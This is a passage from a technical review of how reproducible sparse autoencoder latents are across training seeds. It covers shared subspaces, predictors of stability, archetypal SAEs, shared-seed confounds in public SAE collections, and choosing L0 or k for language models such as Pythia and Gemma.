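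If this explanation is right, stability comes from penalizing activity, whether λ is fixed or a controller adjusts it. A constraint enforced through a multiplier would keep the benefit, while a hard budget would lose some of it. But the explanation also predicts that BatchTopK should be more stable than TopK, because an unnecessary latent on one input takes a slot that another input could have used, which should break some ties. Gerasimov and colleagues found the two almost identical in stability, which counts against the explanation.

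### Different latents in the same subspace

Two runs can also disagree about individual latents while representing the same part of the activation space. Suppose that one SAE has latents along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has latents along

$$\tfrac13(2,\ 2,\ -1) \qquad \tfrac13(-1,\ 2,\ 2) \qquad \tfrac13(2,\ -1,\ 2)$$

These directions are also perpendicular and span the same space. But the highest cosine similarity between a latent in one SAE and a latent in the other is 0.67, so no latent counts as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

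In 96 TopK SAEs trained with different seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of each SAE were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank was 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs.

The effect also appears in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Across seeds, TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding many features into a small subspace is enough to cause instability, though not that it causes all of the instability in language models.

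Unstable latents also contribute less to reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to account for their lower activity. Two dictionaries that share only half their latents may therefore agree on much more than half of what matters for reconstruction.

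Researchers can partly predict which latents will reappear in other runs. Lim and colleagues calculated six statistics for each latent from a single run. The best predictor was *neighbor crowding*, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Crowding alone correctly ranked a stable latent against an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often the latent was active. All six statistics together reached 87%.

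Crowded latents were more stable across runs, although Lim and colleagues had expected crowding to give training more freedom to choose different directions. A latent in a crowded region could pass the threshold by resembling an unrelated neighbor, so they also compared when the matched latents were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches seem genuine. This doesn't contradict the results on shared subspaces, which concern latents that fail to reappear.

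### Similar dictionaries can still activate different latents

People who use an SAE usually care about which latents are active on a given text, and SAEs with similar dictionaries may activate different latents on the same text. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* measures agreement between both the dictionaries and the active latents. The table shows results for SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents, of which 40 are active on each input. The last column converts the reported overlap into an approximate number of latents.

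| Design | Average similarity of matched directions | Active latents in common, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 23 |
| TopK by absolute value | 0.87 | 31 |
| The same, with a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.86 | 28 |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.80 | 22 |

The standard TopK SAEs score about as high as those of Song and colleagues, but two runs agree on only a little over half of the active latents. Selecting latents by absolute value, which lets them take negative values, improves both the score and the agreement between runs. The L0 is the same in every row.

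The other two changes come from a theorem in the paper. It states that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and the same active latents if they meet four conditions:

- Both reconstruct every input with low error.
- The latents active on any two inputs, taken together, have nearly perpendicular directions.
- The latents occur in varied enough combinations.
- Their values vary enough within each combination.

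The penalty encourages perpendicular directions, and the stronger encoder reduces the reconstruction error. On artificial data with independent random directions, all the changes together raised the average similarity from 0.61 to 0.999. The starting value was especially low because the data included negative values, which ordinary TopK cannot represent with a single latent. On Pythia-160M, the stronger encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but the worst agreement. The researchers suspect that training fails to find the solution their theory describes.

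### When a shared starting point looks like agreement

Fel and colleagues proposed *archetypal SAEs* in 2025 to make dictionaries more stable. Each decoder direction is a weighted average of fixed reference points, which come from clustering the activations. Brzozowski and Chung point out that every run started from the same reference points, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. They distinguish *stability*, agreement between runs at the end of training, from *stabilization*, in which runs with different starting points move closer together.

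Their test on Pythia-160M separates the two. The distance in the table is one minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching.

| Design | Starting directions | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | Shared clusters | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK | Shared clusters | 0.112 | 91.4% |

An ordinary TopK SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed much better. In a separate experiment, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts. Over 50 million tokens, the distance from each latent to its nearest neighbor in another run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal design slowed convergence in this setting.

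Public SAEs can have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that all the SAEs in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Earlier research had matched latents between adjacent layers in that collection, which Paulo and Belrose think probably depended on the shared seed.

A shared seed may also have influenced the main results of Borobia and colleagues, who compared SAEs for a language model before and after pruning. When 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights were removed, 52% or 67% of latents had a match, depending on the pruning method. Only about 3% matched between SAEs with different seeds on the unpruned model. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as evidence that they were measuring real effects of pruning. But they used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between models. If both SAEs in each pair started from that seed, much of the agreement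 could come from sharing it.

Most studies that compare seeds also keep the order of the training data fixed, including those by Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues. Fully independent runs might agree even less. In any future comparison of a fixed λ with a controller, starting both runs from the same seed is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it could make them agree more. The researcher also needs pairs with different seeds to measure that effect.

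### Whether settings carry over between layers and models

Lim and colleagues show how differences in scale can interfere with comparisons between models. One of their six statistics is the increase in squared error when a latent is removed, which is also the quantity traded off against λ under an L0 penalty. This statistic varied 142 times as widely in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M. A predictor trained on Pythia ranked GPT-2 latents worse than chance, at 41%, when the statistics were not rescaled, and reached 77% when they were. A λ chosen for one model could likewise be unsuitable for the other.

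A *k* of 64 means 64 active latents in any model, but reproducibility at that *k* can differ between models. After 500 million to a billion tokens, between 56% and 67% of latents were stable at a *k* of 64 in the four models that Lim and colleagues tested. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 generally became more stable in deeper layers. Song and colleagues got the highest agreement at a *k* of 20 for Pythia-160M and 80 for Gemma 2 2B, although the dictionaries also differed in width. The best *k* therefore has to be found for each layer and model.

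### Agreement does not reveal the right L0

Song and colleagues propose finding that value by training SAEs from different seeds at several values of *k* and comparing how well they agree. On artificial data with exactly eight active features per input, the learned directions matched the true ones best when *k* was 8. The match worsened quickly below 8 and slowly above it. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that setting L0 too low is worse than setting it too high.

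However, that experiment measured how well the learned features matched the true ones, which researchers cannot do for a language model. Choosing *k* by agreement between seeds can give a different answer. In language models, agreement mostly falls as *k* rises, so this method tends to favour very sparse SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that the right L0 for Gemma 2 2B is around 200, well above the 80 at which Song and colleagues found the most agreement.

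Latents that mix features could easily reappear in every run. In the theory of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the pressure to mix two features depends on how often they occur together, which is the same for every seed. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement between runs with poor reconstruction may mean that *k* is too low.

Low agreement between runs can also be misleading. When Song and colleagues trained an SAE with 160 latents on data with 80 true features, each feature's best-matching latent had an average similarity of 0.95 to it, but the agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Several different latents could represent the same feature well, and different runs learned different ones.
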